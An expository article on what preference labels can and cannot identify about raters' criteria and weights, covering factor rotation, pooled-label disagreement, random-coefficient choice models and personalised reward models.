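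The opening section's two descriptions of one rater differed only in their units, and changing units gives one free number per criterion. Recombining $K$ criteria gives $K^2$ free numbers, so 4 for two criteria and 25 for five. If $K$ raters have linearly independent weights, meaning that no rater's weights are a linear combination of the others', the developer can use those raters' own overall utilities as the criteria. Anna and Ben then have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on "what Anna likes" and "what Ben likes", and this description fits their choices as well as any other.

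### What survives recombination

Recombining the criteria doesn't change each rater's differences in overall utility, measured in units of that rater's noise. For many purposes, these differences are enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) estimates the table of utilities directly from comparisons by identified users. It assumes that the table is approximately low-rank, so that a few hidden features account for most of it, and sets each user's average score to zero because the choices don't determine it. The method gives margins of error for individual scores and rankings, and none of these depends on what the hidden features are.

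The number of criteria can also be recovered, provided that the raters and responses are varied enough. $K$ raters must have linearly independent weights, and the responses must differ in $K$ linearly independent ways. The table of utility differences then has rank $K$, and no recombination changes its rank. But if every rater's weight on politeness is half her weight on warmth, the two count as one criterion. The choices therefore determine the smallest number of criteria that can reproduce them, which may be lower than the number that raters have in mind.

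Some comparisons between raters also stay the same when the criteria are recombined. If Carla's weights lie midway between Anna's and Ben's in one description, they do so in every equivalent description. But the cosine of the angle between two raters' weight vectors, a common measure of similarity, can change. For Anna and Ben, it is 0.71 when the criteria are accuracy and warmth, and 0 when the criteria are what Anna likes and what Ben likes. A developer who groups raters by this measure may therefore get different groups from two equivalent models. Comparing the raters' overall utilities on a fixed set of responses avoids this problem.

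If all raters have the same weights, their labels identify only one weighted sum of the criteria and are consistent with a single criterion. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in *LEMUR*, which trains simulated robots from the preferences of several teachers. Each label constrains only one combination of the $K$ criteria, so a teacher who always judges by the same weights leaves the other $K - 1$ directions undetermined. *LEMUR* therefore has each teacher judge under slightly different trade-offs, drawn at random around the teacher's own. People may find it hard to judge as if speed mattered a little more to them than it does.

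Even with one criterion, the choices may not determine its sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models experts who share one reward function but differ in how reliably they follow it, including some who systematically prefer the worse option. The choices identify the reward only up to a shift and a change of scale, with a matching change in every expert's reliability. Because the scale factor can be negative, the choices alone can't distinguish a group in which most experts follow the reward from one in which most experts go against the opposite reward.

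### Restrictions that could fix the criteria

To choose among the equivalent descriptions, a developer has to know or assume something about the weights or the criterion utilities. The several assumptions that statisticians normally use suit psychological tests better than chatbot ratings.

Chen and colleagues explain that known zero loadings rule out mixtures of traits in a designed test. Known ties between responses can likewise rule out mixtures of criteria. To fix accuracy, the developer needs $K - 1$ pairs of responses that tie on accuracy and whose differences on the other criteria are linearly independent. Any new "accuracy" that mixed in another criterion would then differ on at least one of these pairs. With five criteria, each criterion needs four such pairs, after which only the units remain free. Zeros in the table of weights work the same way if the developer knows that certain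 raters are indifferent to certain criteria. But few people are wholly indifferent to accuracy, and a developer who hasn't measured the accuracy of two free-form answers can't know that they tie.

A weaker assumption, called sparsity, is that most entries in one of the tables are zero, although nobody knows which. Researchers then choose the rotation that gives the most zeros, or the most entries close to zero. This can pick the wrong criteria even in the example of Anna and Ben, whose true weights contain one zero, while their weights on "what Anna likes" and "what Ben likes" contain two. More raters don't necessarily help. Suppose a third of them care only about accuracy, a third only about warmth and a third equally about both. Taking accuracy and warmth as the criteria gives two thirds of the raters a zero, but so does taking accuracy and the average of accuracy and warmth, so the two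 pairs tie. Sparsity identifies the right criteria only if people with few concerns outnumber people who share any particular mixture of concerns, and raters of ordinary answers probably care at least a little about most things.

Zeros can also separate groups of criteria without separating the criteria within a group. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) assumes that every rater's reward depends on all the legitimate qualities of a response, and that no irrelevant quality, such as perhaps length, affects every rater. Under these and further technical conditions, it proves that its method recovers the legitimate qualities as a group, up to an invertible transformation. This may be enough to remove a bias, but accuracy and warmth can still be mixed inside the group. If everyone slightly prefers long answers, the second assumption fails and length can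 no longer be separated from what raters legitimately want.

It seems reasonable to assume that weights are never negative, so that nobody prefers an answer for being inaccurate. This assumption doesn't exclude the sum and difference in the example, since Anna's and Ben's weights on both are non-negative. Adding a rater who cares only about warmth would exclude them, because her weights on the sum and difference would be 0.5 and −0.5. But infinitely many other descriptions would remain. For instance, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on accuracy and warmth become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) if the new criteria are 1.125 times accuracy minus 0.125 times warmth, and 1.125 times warmth minus 0.125 times accuracy.

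If the weights must also sum to one, three criteria can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, with each rater as a point in it. Any larger triangle that contains all the points fits the same choices. To fix the corners, the developer must assume that, for each criterion, some rater cares about that criterion alone, and then choose a triangle with a rater at every corner.

Non-negative weights are also the wrong assumption for qualities that some raters like and others dislike, such as warmth, jokes or long answers. To represent disagreement about warmth, a model without negative weights needs two criteria, such as warmth and curtness, while a model that allows negative weights needs only one. Recombining the criteria therefore preserves their number only if the rule about signs stays the same.

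**Independent, non-normal weights.** Suppose the weights on accuracy and warmth are independent across raters, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a graph with one axis for each weight, the raters fill a square. If the criteria are replaced by the sum and difference of accuracy and warmth, the raters fill a diamond. These new weights are not independent, because a rater with the maximum weight of 1 on the sum must have a weight of 0 on the difference, while a rater with 0.5 on the sum can have anything from −0.5 to 0.5 on the difference. In general, if the weights are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, the only recombinations that preserve independence are changes of order, sign and unit. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, is based on this result.

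Normal distributions are the exception. If the weights on two criteria are independent and normal with equal variances, the weights on the criteria's sum and difference are independent too, so independence can't show which pair is the original. Thurstonian models for questionnaires assume normal traits, so this method doesn't work for them. Independence is also doubtful for raters, since a person who cares about accuracy may care about safety for the same reasons. The method also depends on the exact shape of the distribution, so it needs many raters whose weights the developer can estimate precisely.

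Suppose two answers differ on only one criterion, as when an editor corrects the number of days in the friendly answer about rice and changes nothing else. Each rater's utility difference between the two versions is then her accuracy weight times a number that is the same for all raters, so the choices show how strongly each rater cares about accuracy compared with other raters. They still don't show how accurate the remaining answers are, because replacing every accuracy utility $u_1$ by $u_1 + 0.3u_2$ and every warmth weight $w_{i2}$ by $w_{i2} - 0.3w_{i1}$ leaves all overall utilities and accuracy weights unchanged. Determining everything but the units requires, for each of the $K$ criteria, a pair that differs only on that criterion. Such pairs are plausible for a factual error but much less so for warmth, because a warmer answer usually has more words and may also seem more trustworthy.

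### When raters can answer "incomparable"

Another approach is to let raters give more than two answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study an expert who may judge that *a* is better, that *b* is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model describes a single expert whose overall utility is the unweighted sum of the criterion utilities, so the scale of each criterion's utility already reflects its importance.

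Let $\delta_k = u_k(a) - u_k(b)$, and let $\mathrm{sd}(\delta)$ be the standard deviation of these $K$ differences. Each possible answer has a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| *a* is better | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$ |
| *b* is better | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$ |
| equal | $\alpha$ |
| incomparable | $\beta + \gamma\sqrt{K}\,\mathrm{sd}(\delta)$ |

The expert gives each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the expert's general tendencies to respond "equal" and "incomparable", and $\gamma$ is sensitivity to conflict between the criteria. If the answers about rice differ by 2 on accuracy and −2 on warmth, and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expert calls them incomparable with probability 0.47 and equal with probability 0.31. For two answers that tie on both criteria, the probabilities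 are 0.17 for incomparable and 0.48 for equal. An expert forced to choose would pick each answer half the time in both cases, so the two extra responses do provide information about conflict.

Drago and colleagues prove what this information can identify when the criterion utilities are linear functions of known features and the comparisons are sufficiently varied. With $k$ features, the comparisons must include at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences. Under these conditions, the overall utility is always identified. If there are two criteria, they are identified up to their order and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the criteria remain possible, now in the ordinary geometric sense.

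The model depends only on the sum of the differences and their spread. With two criteria, if the differences have a sum of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, they must be 3 and 1 in some order. With three criteria, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and spread, even though *a* is worse on two criteria in the first set and on only one in the second. Rotating all the data by 30 degrees around the line where the three criteria are equal turns the first set into the second without changing the probability of any answer.

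Changing the scale of the conflict can change which criteria favour *a*. Tripling the deviations of 3 and 1 from their average gives 5 and −1, and dividing $\gamma$ by three restores all the probabilities. The data therefore can't show whether *a* is better on both criteria or only on one. A system that maximises the sum of the learned criteria still makes the best choice according to the true sum, because the data identify the sum.

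The result for two criteria also depends on the assumed form of the "incomparable" score. A response that is better by 5 on one criterion and by 1 on the other presents no conflict, but its differences have a large spread. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures the size of the disagreement and ignores its sign. They show that with two or three criteria, a suitable $\gamma$ can still make a clear preference more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option is better on everything, but that no compliant $\gamma$ does so for four or more. They also assume that the number of criteria is known and that "incomparable" reflects a conflict. A rater might instead answer "incomparable" because she can't check a medical claim, and her label would then contain no information about how accuracy and warmth conflict.

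### Ideal points and learned distances

The weighted sum is itself an assumption, and one might hope that a different rule for combining criteria would leave less freedom. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study raters who prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal point, with a measure of distance that all raters share and that the method also has to learn. If response $a$ has features $x_a$ and rater $i$ has the ideal point $z_i$, the squared distance is

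$$(x_a - z_i)^\top M (x_a - z_i),$$

where the matrix $M$ determines how much each feature counts and how features interact.

In this model, the comparisons needed to learn $M$ can be divided among the raters. With $d$ features, $M$ contains $D = d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers and each ideal point contains $d$. Even if raters could report the exact difference between two squared distances, $N$ raters would have to make at least $D + dN$ comparisons. For ten features, one rater would need 65 comparisons, but a hundred raters would need only about 11 each. The comparisons must also involve at least $D + d + 1$ responses, which is 66 for ten features. These counts are necessary but not sufficient, and Canal and colleagues construct a case that meets them and still has no unique solution. They also describe a simpler failure, with fewer responses than the minimum, in which each response has a single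 feature of its own and each rater's ideal point is equally far from all the responses. Every comparison is then a tie, so the comparisons cannot determine the ideal points or the scale of the distance.

These results avoid the recombination problem because they assume that the features $x_a$ are known. If the features are hidden, we can transform them by any invertible matrix $R$, transform the ideal points in the same way and adjust $M$ so that every distance stays the same. Requiring $M$ to give ordinary Euclidean distance rules out stretching and skewing, but rotating the whole space still preserves every distance and mixes accuracy with warmth.

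Political scientists study votes in legislatures with ideal-point models, which give each legislator a hidden position. A legislator at $\theta_i$ compares the squared distances to the outcomes of a yes vote and a no vote. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, show that $\theta_i^2$ cancels, as it does for two questionnaire statements about the same trait. The probability of a yes vote is then $\Phi(\alpha_j + \beta_j\theta_i)$, an ordinary item response model with loading $\beta_j$. In several dimensions, the same cancellation turns the model back into a weighted sum, with one additional criterion that has the same weight for everyone. Researchers may therefore count $K + 1$ criteria in a weighted-sum model where an ideal-point model has $K$ dimensions.

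### Reward models with shared features and personal weights

Developers have begun to personalise language models by fitting models of the form $T = WU$, with a neural network replacing the table $U$. The network computes a few shared features of each answer, and each user has a short list of weights. A new user needs to label only a few pairs because the network has already learned the features.

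*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow weights of either sign and point out that the factorisation is not unique, because any invertible matrix can recombine the features if the weights are adjusted to compensate. They penalise the squared size of the weights, which limits their scale and makes training more stable. But rotating a weight vector doesn't change its size, so the penalty can't distinguish between rotated descriptions. Training starts from a singular value decomposition of the observed choices, which probably influences the features it learns.

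Recombining the features doesn't matter for personalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers each compare 15 pairs of answers, estimated each volunteer's weights from these choices, and generated answers to suit them. In 15 further comparisons per person, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). Recombining the features would have left each volunteer's overall utilities unchanged, and so also their ranking of possible answers.

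Recombination becomes a problem when researchers interpret the features separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each shared feature as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, and each weight as the importance of that style to a user. But the weighted sum can stay the same if one feature mixes conciseness with formality, as long as the other features and the weights change to match.

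To interpret each feature, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on it and asked for a label. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", resembled the attributes they had used to create the data. This is evidence that the method can find meaningful features, but the conditions were favourable. Language models simulated the users, and each user had exactly two preferences out of seven possible attributes, so the true weights were sparse. Real raters' weights may not be. GPT-4 would also probably find a plausible label for a feature that mixes several attributes, since the answers at its extremes would still differ in describable ways.

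Another obstacle is that Shenfeld and colleagues needed several users to judge the same pairs, which most datasets don't provide. PRISM, for example, has 1,500 users but almost no overlap in the pairs they judged, so the researchers added judgements by language models until each prompt had 50. On this enlarged dataset, using more than six features brought little further improvement. Six may therefore be a fair estimate of how many criteria the combined labels can support, but some of the variation among users came from the language models that simulated them.

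### Principal components of answers

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to extract several criteria without any record of who labelled what. For each pair, they subtract the internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred answer to get a difference $z$. They then use principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions along which $z$ varies most, and treat each direction as a reward feature.

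This does choose a rotation, but the labels barely affect which one. The components come from the average of $zz^\top$. If a rater had preferred the other answer, $z$ would become $-z$, and the average would be the same because $(-z)(-z)^\top = zz^\top$. The labels can affect the components only through the step that centres the differences on zero. The components therefore mainly describe how the answers in the dataset differ, rather than what raters care about. The method also requires the directions to be perpendicular for mathematical convenience, but accuracy and warmth needn't be perpendicular in a language model's representation.

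To interpret the components, Luo and colleagues tested the leading 100 on benchmarks for separate attributes and noted which did best on each. With a small Gemma model, component 9 was among the best for user-friendliness, with an accuracy of 0.80, and was the best for humour, with 0.96. Component 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Selecting the best of 100 components inflates the accuracy somewhat. If all 100 gave random answers on 80 pairs, the best would have an accuracy of about 0.64. The observed accuracies are well above this, so the components contain information about these attributes. But a component that is best for two attributes can't be named after either on this evidence, and being best for one doesn't show that a component is insensitive to the rest.

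### Do the learned weights differ between people?

All these methods need raters whose weights differ. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether such differences help predict choices. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. They interpreted only overall reward functions, because a suitable $R$ can give a single feature any desired similarity to a concept without changing any prediction.

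On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, their model predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the reward model it started from. Removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.19. Individual weights didn't improve predictions even for users with more than 200 labelled pairs. On PRISM, the personal deviations didn't reliably help either.

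The method can detect personal weights when they are strong enough. With simulated users whose preferences conflicted, a user's own reward function was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference signal to PRISM, with opposite directions for two groups of users, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. They caution that the original data could still contain weaker preferences, or preferences that their representation doesn't capture. But for a developer who uses this model and these labels, it is almost as if all raters shared the same weights. The labels support one weighted sum, and raters differ too little for the developer to recover what went into it.

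The simulated users also show a limitation of non-negative weights. With one shared feature, LoRe predicted their choices no better than chance, at 0.51, while the model with signed weights reached 0.89. LoRe reached the same level with two features, as expected if it needs one feature for liking something and another for disliking it.

### What would justify the name "helpfulness"

High predictive accuracy doesn't justify naming a model's features after human values. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation, and all its features converged on the direction that represents this difference in format. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98, but it fell to about 0.59 once both answers had the same format.

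The name given to a dimension can mislead even when there is only one dimension and nothing to recombine. Seo and colleagues note that the standard method for placing members of the US Congress on a scale from liberal to conservative ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69 per cent of Democrats in the 116th House. She and her allies sometimes voted against their party because they found a bill too moderate, but the model's data showed only that they had voted with Republicans. When Seo and colleagues allowed for occasional protest votes, the model placed her in the progressive wing. They could recognise this as an improvement because her political positions are well documented outside the votes.

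Researchers can look for similar outside evidence on a reward feature by comparing it with a direction that represents a concept. A language model writes pairs of answers that differ in, say, fluency, and the average difference between their representations gives the direction. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts, giving two language models the same instructions. The cosine similarity between the directions from the two sets of examples was 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition, and averaged 0.67 across the six concepts. The concept alignments they reported for their shared reward direction were much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.08, so a match with "helpfulness" may depend on which model wrote the examples.

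A better test is to collect separate judgements of which answer is more helpful and check whether some combination of all the learned features predicts them. The result doesn't depend on the rotation, because every equivalent set of features allows the same combinations. A good prediction shows that the features contain information about helpfulness, but not that feature 3 is helpfulness or that raters chose answers for being helpful, since helpfulness may be correlated with something else they wanted.

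Even when one criterion is correctly identified as accuracy, a rater's weight on it depends on how the other criteria are defined. For example, if accuracy is left unchanged but warmth is replaced by warmth minus half the accuracy, each rater's accuracy weight must rise by half their warmth weight to keep all choices the same. Ben's accuracy weight then goes from 0.5 to 0.75, while Anna's stays at 1. A developer who wants to say how much Ben cares about accuracy therefore has to specify all the other criteria too.

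## What pooled labels say about disagreement

So far the developer has known who gave each label. Many developers have only pooled labels, which combine many raters' choices without recording who made each one. For each pair of answers, pooled labels give only the share of raters who picked the first.

Suppose half of the raters pick the curt answer about rice and half pick the friendly one. Perhaps they are all guessing, and each would pick either answer equally often if asked again. Perhaps half firmly prefer the curt answer and the other half the friendly one. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, but the form has no option for saying so. The developer might ignore the split in the first case, train a separate model for each group in the second, and look for a better question in the third.

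### What one split leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate exactly how much a single share leaves open. In their model, a rater privately responds +1 if she prefers *a*, −1 if she prefers *b*, and 0 if she has no strict preference, for whatever reason. Her response can change from one occasion to the next. Let $y_i$ be rater $i$'s average response. Three quantities then describe the population:

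- $\mu$, the average of $y_i$ over raters, is the overall direction of preference.
- $\tau$, the variance of $y_i$ between raters, is persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that are 0.

If the form allows only two answers, and raters without a preference toss a fair coin, the share for *a* is $(1+\mu)/2$. Pooled labels therefore determine $\mu$. They are compatible with every combination of the other two quantities that satisfies

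$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

If 70 per cent of raters choose *a*, for example, $\mu$ is 0.4, but $\tau$ and $\alpha$ can still vary. If every rater chooses *a* with probability 0.7, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both 0. If 70 per cent firmly prefer *a* and 30 per cent firmly prefer *b*, $\tau$ is 0.84. If 40 per cent firmly prefer *a* and the other 60 per cent have no preference and split evenly, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.24.

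### Asking twice and allowing raters to abstain

Suppose the same rater judges the same pair twice, and code each choice as +1 or −1. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the product of her two choices has the average $y_i^2$. Averaging over raters and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves the variance of $y_i$, so

$$\tau = \mathrm{Cov}(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}) = E[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}] - \mu^2.$$

Two different raters disagree more often than one rater contradicts herself, and the difference between the two rates is $\tau/2$. If different raters disagree 50 per cent of the time and a rater contradicts herself 20 per cent of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6. The developer needs to know only whether two labels came from the same person, not who that person is.

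Repeats reveal the two firm camps but don't distinguish guessing from having no preference. An abstain option does, because $\alpha$ is then the share of raters who use it:

| Population behind a 50–50 split | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Rater repeats her choice | Rater abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
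| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

These results assume that real raters behave like those in the model. Someone who guesses the first time may remember her choice and repeat it for consistency. If all raters guess and half of them do this, the covariance is 0.5, which looks like substantial disagreement. The results also assume that raters without a preference are equally likely to pick either answer. If they tend to pick the longer one, pooled labels don't determine even $\mu$. An abstention doesn't show whether the rater saw a tie or couldn't compare the answers. The "incomparable" label of Drago and colleagues is meant to capture that distinction.

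Saravanan and colleagues also point out that $\tau$ includes any stable difference between raters. Two people with the same values may disagree persistently because they understand the task differently.

The paper's experiments used only simulated pairs, which had the same shares but different values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and tested whether a simple rule could choose the right response to each. With 512 ordinary labels per pair, the rule did little better than chance. It became reliable only when it also had repeats and abstentions. These results confirm the algebra but don't show to what extent people's repeated judgements are independent. The method could also need a lot of data. For the values in this test, the paper's worst-case guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 ordinary labels on a single pair, though the simulations used at most 64 repeats.

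### What other pairs can add

Saravanan and colleagues analyse each pair separately and assume nothing about how a rater's choices on different pairs are related. The natural objection is that each rater keeps the same weights from pair to pair, so patterns in a rater's choices across pairs may provide information that a single pair can't.

This is correct if the criterion utilities are known. Let $d$ be the list of criterion differences between *a* and *b*, and let the weights vary normally across raters with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the share of raters who pick *a* is

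$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{m \cdot d}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + d'Sd}}\right).$$

Disagreement about the weights adds the variance term $d'Sd$. Suppose *a* is better by 3 on accuracy and worse by 1 on warmth, the average weights are (1, 1), and the noise variance is 1. If every rater has these weights, 98 per cent pick *a*. If the weights vary independently across raters, each with variance 1, so that $S$ is the identity matrix, only 73 per cent do.

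A share of 73 per cent on this pair alone wouldn't show that raters differ, because identical raters with smaller weights could produce it too. In the table, identical raters with weights of about (0.44, 0.72) match the varied raters on two pairs but not on the others:

| Differences in accuracy and warmth | Identical raters, weights (1, 1) | Varied raters, average (1, 1) | Identical raters, weights (0.44, 0.72) |
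|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 98% | 73% | 73% |
| (1, 1) | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 0) | 84% | 76% | 67% |
| (30, −10) | 100% | 74% | 100% |

The last row shows the clearest sign of disagreement. When the answers differ enormously, noise hardly matters and identical raters become unanimous, but varied raters stay split. About 26 per cent of them have weights that favour *b*, and larger differences only make those raters surer.

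With two criteria and the noise variance fixed at 1, the model has five unknowns: two means, two variances and a covariance. Shares on five suitably different pairs can determine them, unless the average weights are both zero, in which case every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever $S$ is.

### Raters with opposite weights

The normal distribution is an assumption, and economists have asked how much they can learn without it. In a random-coefficient model, the weights vary across people according to an unknown distribution $f$. If the noise is logistic, the share for *a* satisfies

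$$P(a \text{ over } b) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \int \left[\sigma(w \cdot d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right] f(w)\, dw,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. Replacing $w$ by $-w$ reverses the sign of the bracket. A rater with weights $w$ and a rater with weights $-w$ therefore cancel each other on every pair, and pooled labels from any number of pairs can't reveal what their weights are.

For example, if half of the raters have weights (1, 1), the other half could be divided evenly between (2, −1) and (−2, 1), or between (0, 3) and (0, −3), without changing the share of labels for either option in any pair. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use the extreme case of a population made up of two equal groups with opposite weights. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, whatever the weights. They conclude that binary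 comparisons can't identify hidden types of rater when each rater gives only one label, however many raters there are.

This conclusion is too strong if no two raters have exactly opposite weights. Such raters would disagree about every criterion, so if one liked accuracy, the other would dislike it. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) shows that binary choices identify the distribution of weights if everyone's weights lie in the same half of the space, which is true whenever one weight has the same sign for everybody. Economists can often assume this of price, and a developer might assume it of accuracy. The assumption is partly testable, because it restricts the choice shares.

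But raters can have nearly opposite weights. If some have weights (0.1, 2) on accuracy and warmth and equally many have (0.1, −2), their preferences cancel almost completely in the pooled labels unless the answers differ greatly in accuracy. Gautier and Kitamura also require attributes that vary without limit in every direction, because they make no assumption about the shape of the noise.

Limiting the number of types is another way to restrict the distribution. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study two types of rater, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. If there are at least five options and the data include every pair, the shares identify both types "generically", which means for all parameter values except a set with zero volume. The exceptions include two equal groups with opposite preferences. The result doesn't require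 the criteria to be known. Five options give ten pairs, enough for the nine unknowns, which are four relative worths for each type and one group size. Four options give only six pairs for seven unknowns, so five is the minimum when the group sizes are unknown.

Even when the distribution is identifiable, estimating it can take a lot of data. In Gautier and Kitamura's model, small errors in the shares can produce large errors in the estimated distribution. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) proves that binary choices identify quantities such as the median weight only irregularly. Roughly, no estimator of the median has the usual property that four times as much data halves the error. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves the same for the logit model with several options. A developer may therefore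 learn the average weight on accuracy fairly easily but need far more labels to learn what fraction of raters hardly care about it.

### Choosing among three answers

Opposite raters no longer cancel if each rater chooses the best of three answers. Suppose a warm, a neutral and a curt answer have warmth utilities of 1, 0 and −1 and are otherwise equal, and that the noise is again logistic. In all three populations below, every pair of these answers splits 50 to 50:

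| Weights on warmth | Share that picks the neutral answer from all three |
|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 33% |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 24% |
| 2 for half, −2 for half | 12% |

When raters are divided about warmth, the neutral answer is seldom anyone's favourite. Its low share of first choices is evidence of disagreement, because the pairwise splits show that it isn't simply worse than the other answers.

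The general reason is the shape of the logistic curve. If one of several equally good answers improves slightly on one criterion, its share of choices rises in proportion to raters' average weight on that criterion, with a correction that depends on the average squared weight and on how much the curve bends at the starting share. The correction vanishes with two answers, because the starting share is one half, where the curve doesn't bend. With three answers, the share starts at one third, where the curve bends, and the correction makes it possible to tell how much the weights vary.

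Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices among several options identify the whole distribution of weights without assuming anything about its shape. Unlike proofs in related work, theirs needs only small variation in the options' characteristics. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models with four conditions. Raters must choose from at least three answers. The known features of the answers must vary in every direction around zero. The weights must be independent of the features, which would fail if, say, medical experts received mostly medical questions. The distribution of weights must not have extremely heavy tails.

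Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities. Two of these, each shared by 30 per cent of the raters, were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice, from either two or three phrases. An algorithm alternated between estimating each rater's type and training a separate language model for each type. They then measured how often the best of these models for each personality predicted its preferences:

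| Training data | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from two phrases | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One choice from three phrases | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known, many labels | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choosing from three phrases improved predictions for the opposite personalities, as the theory suggests, but the predictions were still far less accurate than when the types were known. A choice from three also contains more information than a choice from two, so part of the gain may be unrelated to identification.

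A ranking of three answers helps partly because it links several comparisons to one person. Binary labels linked by rater can do the same. If half the raters put a weight of 2 on warmth and half put −2, about 40 per cent of raters pick the warmer answer in both comparisons, warm against neutral and neutral against curt. If everyone guesses, 25 per cent do. With enough varied binary choices from one rater, a developer can recover that rater's weights, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of choices needed grows with the number of features.

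Longer rankings can separate more types. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), full rankings of ten options generically identify up to 24 types under the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining option. But identification fails in exceptional cases once there are six or more types.

### When the criteria are hidden

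The random-coefficient theorems treat $d$ as known, but holistic labels don't include measurements of accuracy and warmth. In the earlier example, varied raters and differences of (3, −1) gave a share of 73 per cent. Identical raters with weights (1, 1) give the same share if the differences are (0.9, −0.3), so a developer who can't measure the differences can't rule out identical raters.

The problem is worst when raters compare only two answers per prompt. A model of identical raters with a single hidden criterion can then exactly match the share of raters who preferred each answer, because the developer can set the difference in utility between the two answers to the log odds of that share. The labels therefore can't show that raters disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that pooled labels don't even determine the raters' average utility when the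 criteria are unknown.

Claims about how the weights vary together also depend on how the criteria are defined. Recombining the criteria changes $S$ as well as $m$, and if $S$ is invertible, some recombination turns it into the identity matrix. A finding that raters who value accuracy also value safety may therefore disappear in an equivalent description.

A developer could treat the numbers in a language model's internal representation of an answer as the known features. If the weighted-sum model is correct, the theorems would then apply to the weights on those numbers. But the numbers don't measure accuracy or warmth, and there are usually thousands of them. With 4,096 features, a covariance matrix of the weights has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

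Comparing several answers to the same prompt can reveal more, because the shares may contradict the assumption that raters are identical. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which 84 per cent of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58 per cent favoured M&M's over fruit snacks. From these shares, a single Bradley-Terry model would predict 88 per cent for KitKat over fruit snacks, but the observed share was 61 per cent. Differences in taste could easily explain this gap if, for example, 39 per cent of people like fruit snacks best while most people prefer KitKat to M&M's. Alternatively, everyone may have similar tastes but find a chocolate bar hard to compare with fruit snacks.

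Some patterns in pooled labels can separate differences in taste from difficulty in comparing options. Suppose 90 per cent choose *a* over *b* and 90 per cent choose *b* over *c*. If everybody has a fixed ranking, at most 10 per cent prefer *b* to *a* and at most 10 per cent prefer *c* to *b*, so at least 80 per cent must prefer *a* to *c*. Si shows that a share of 60 per cent for *a* over *c* can't come from differences in taste alone, even if individual choices are noisy, as long as the noise depends only on utilities. Difficulty in comparing *a* with *c* would explain it. Now suppose two thirds prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds *b* to *c* and two thirds *c* to *a*. Three equal groups with different rankings can produce this pattern, but no single ranking can, however hard the comparisons are.

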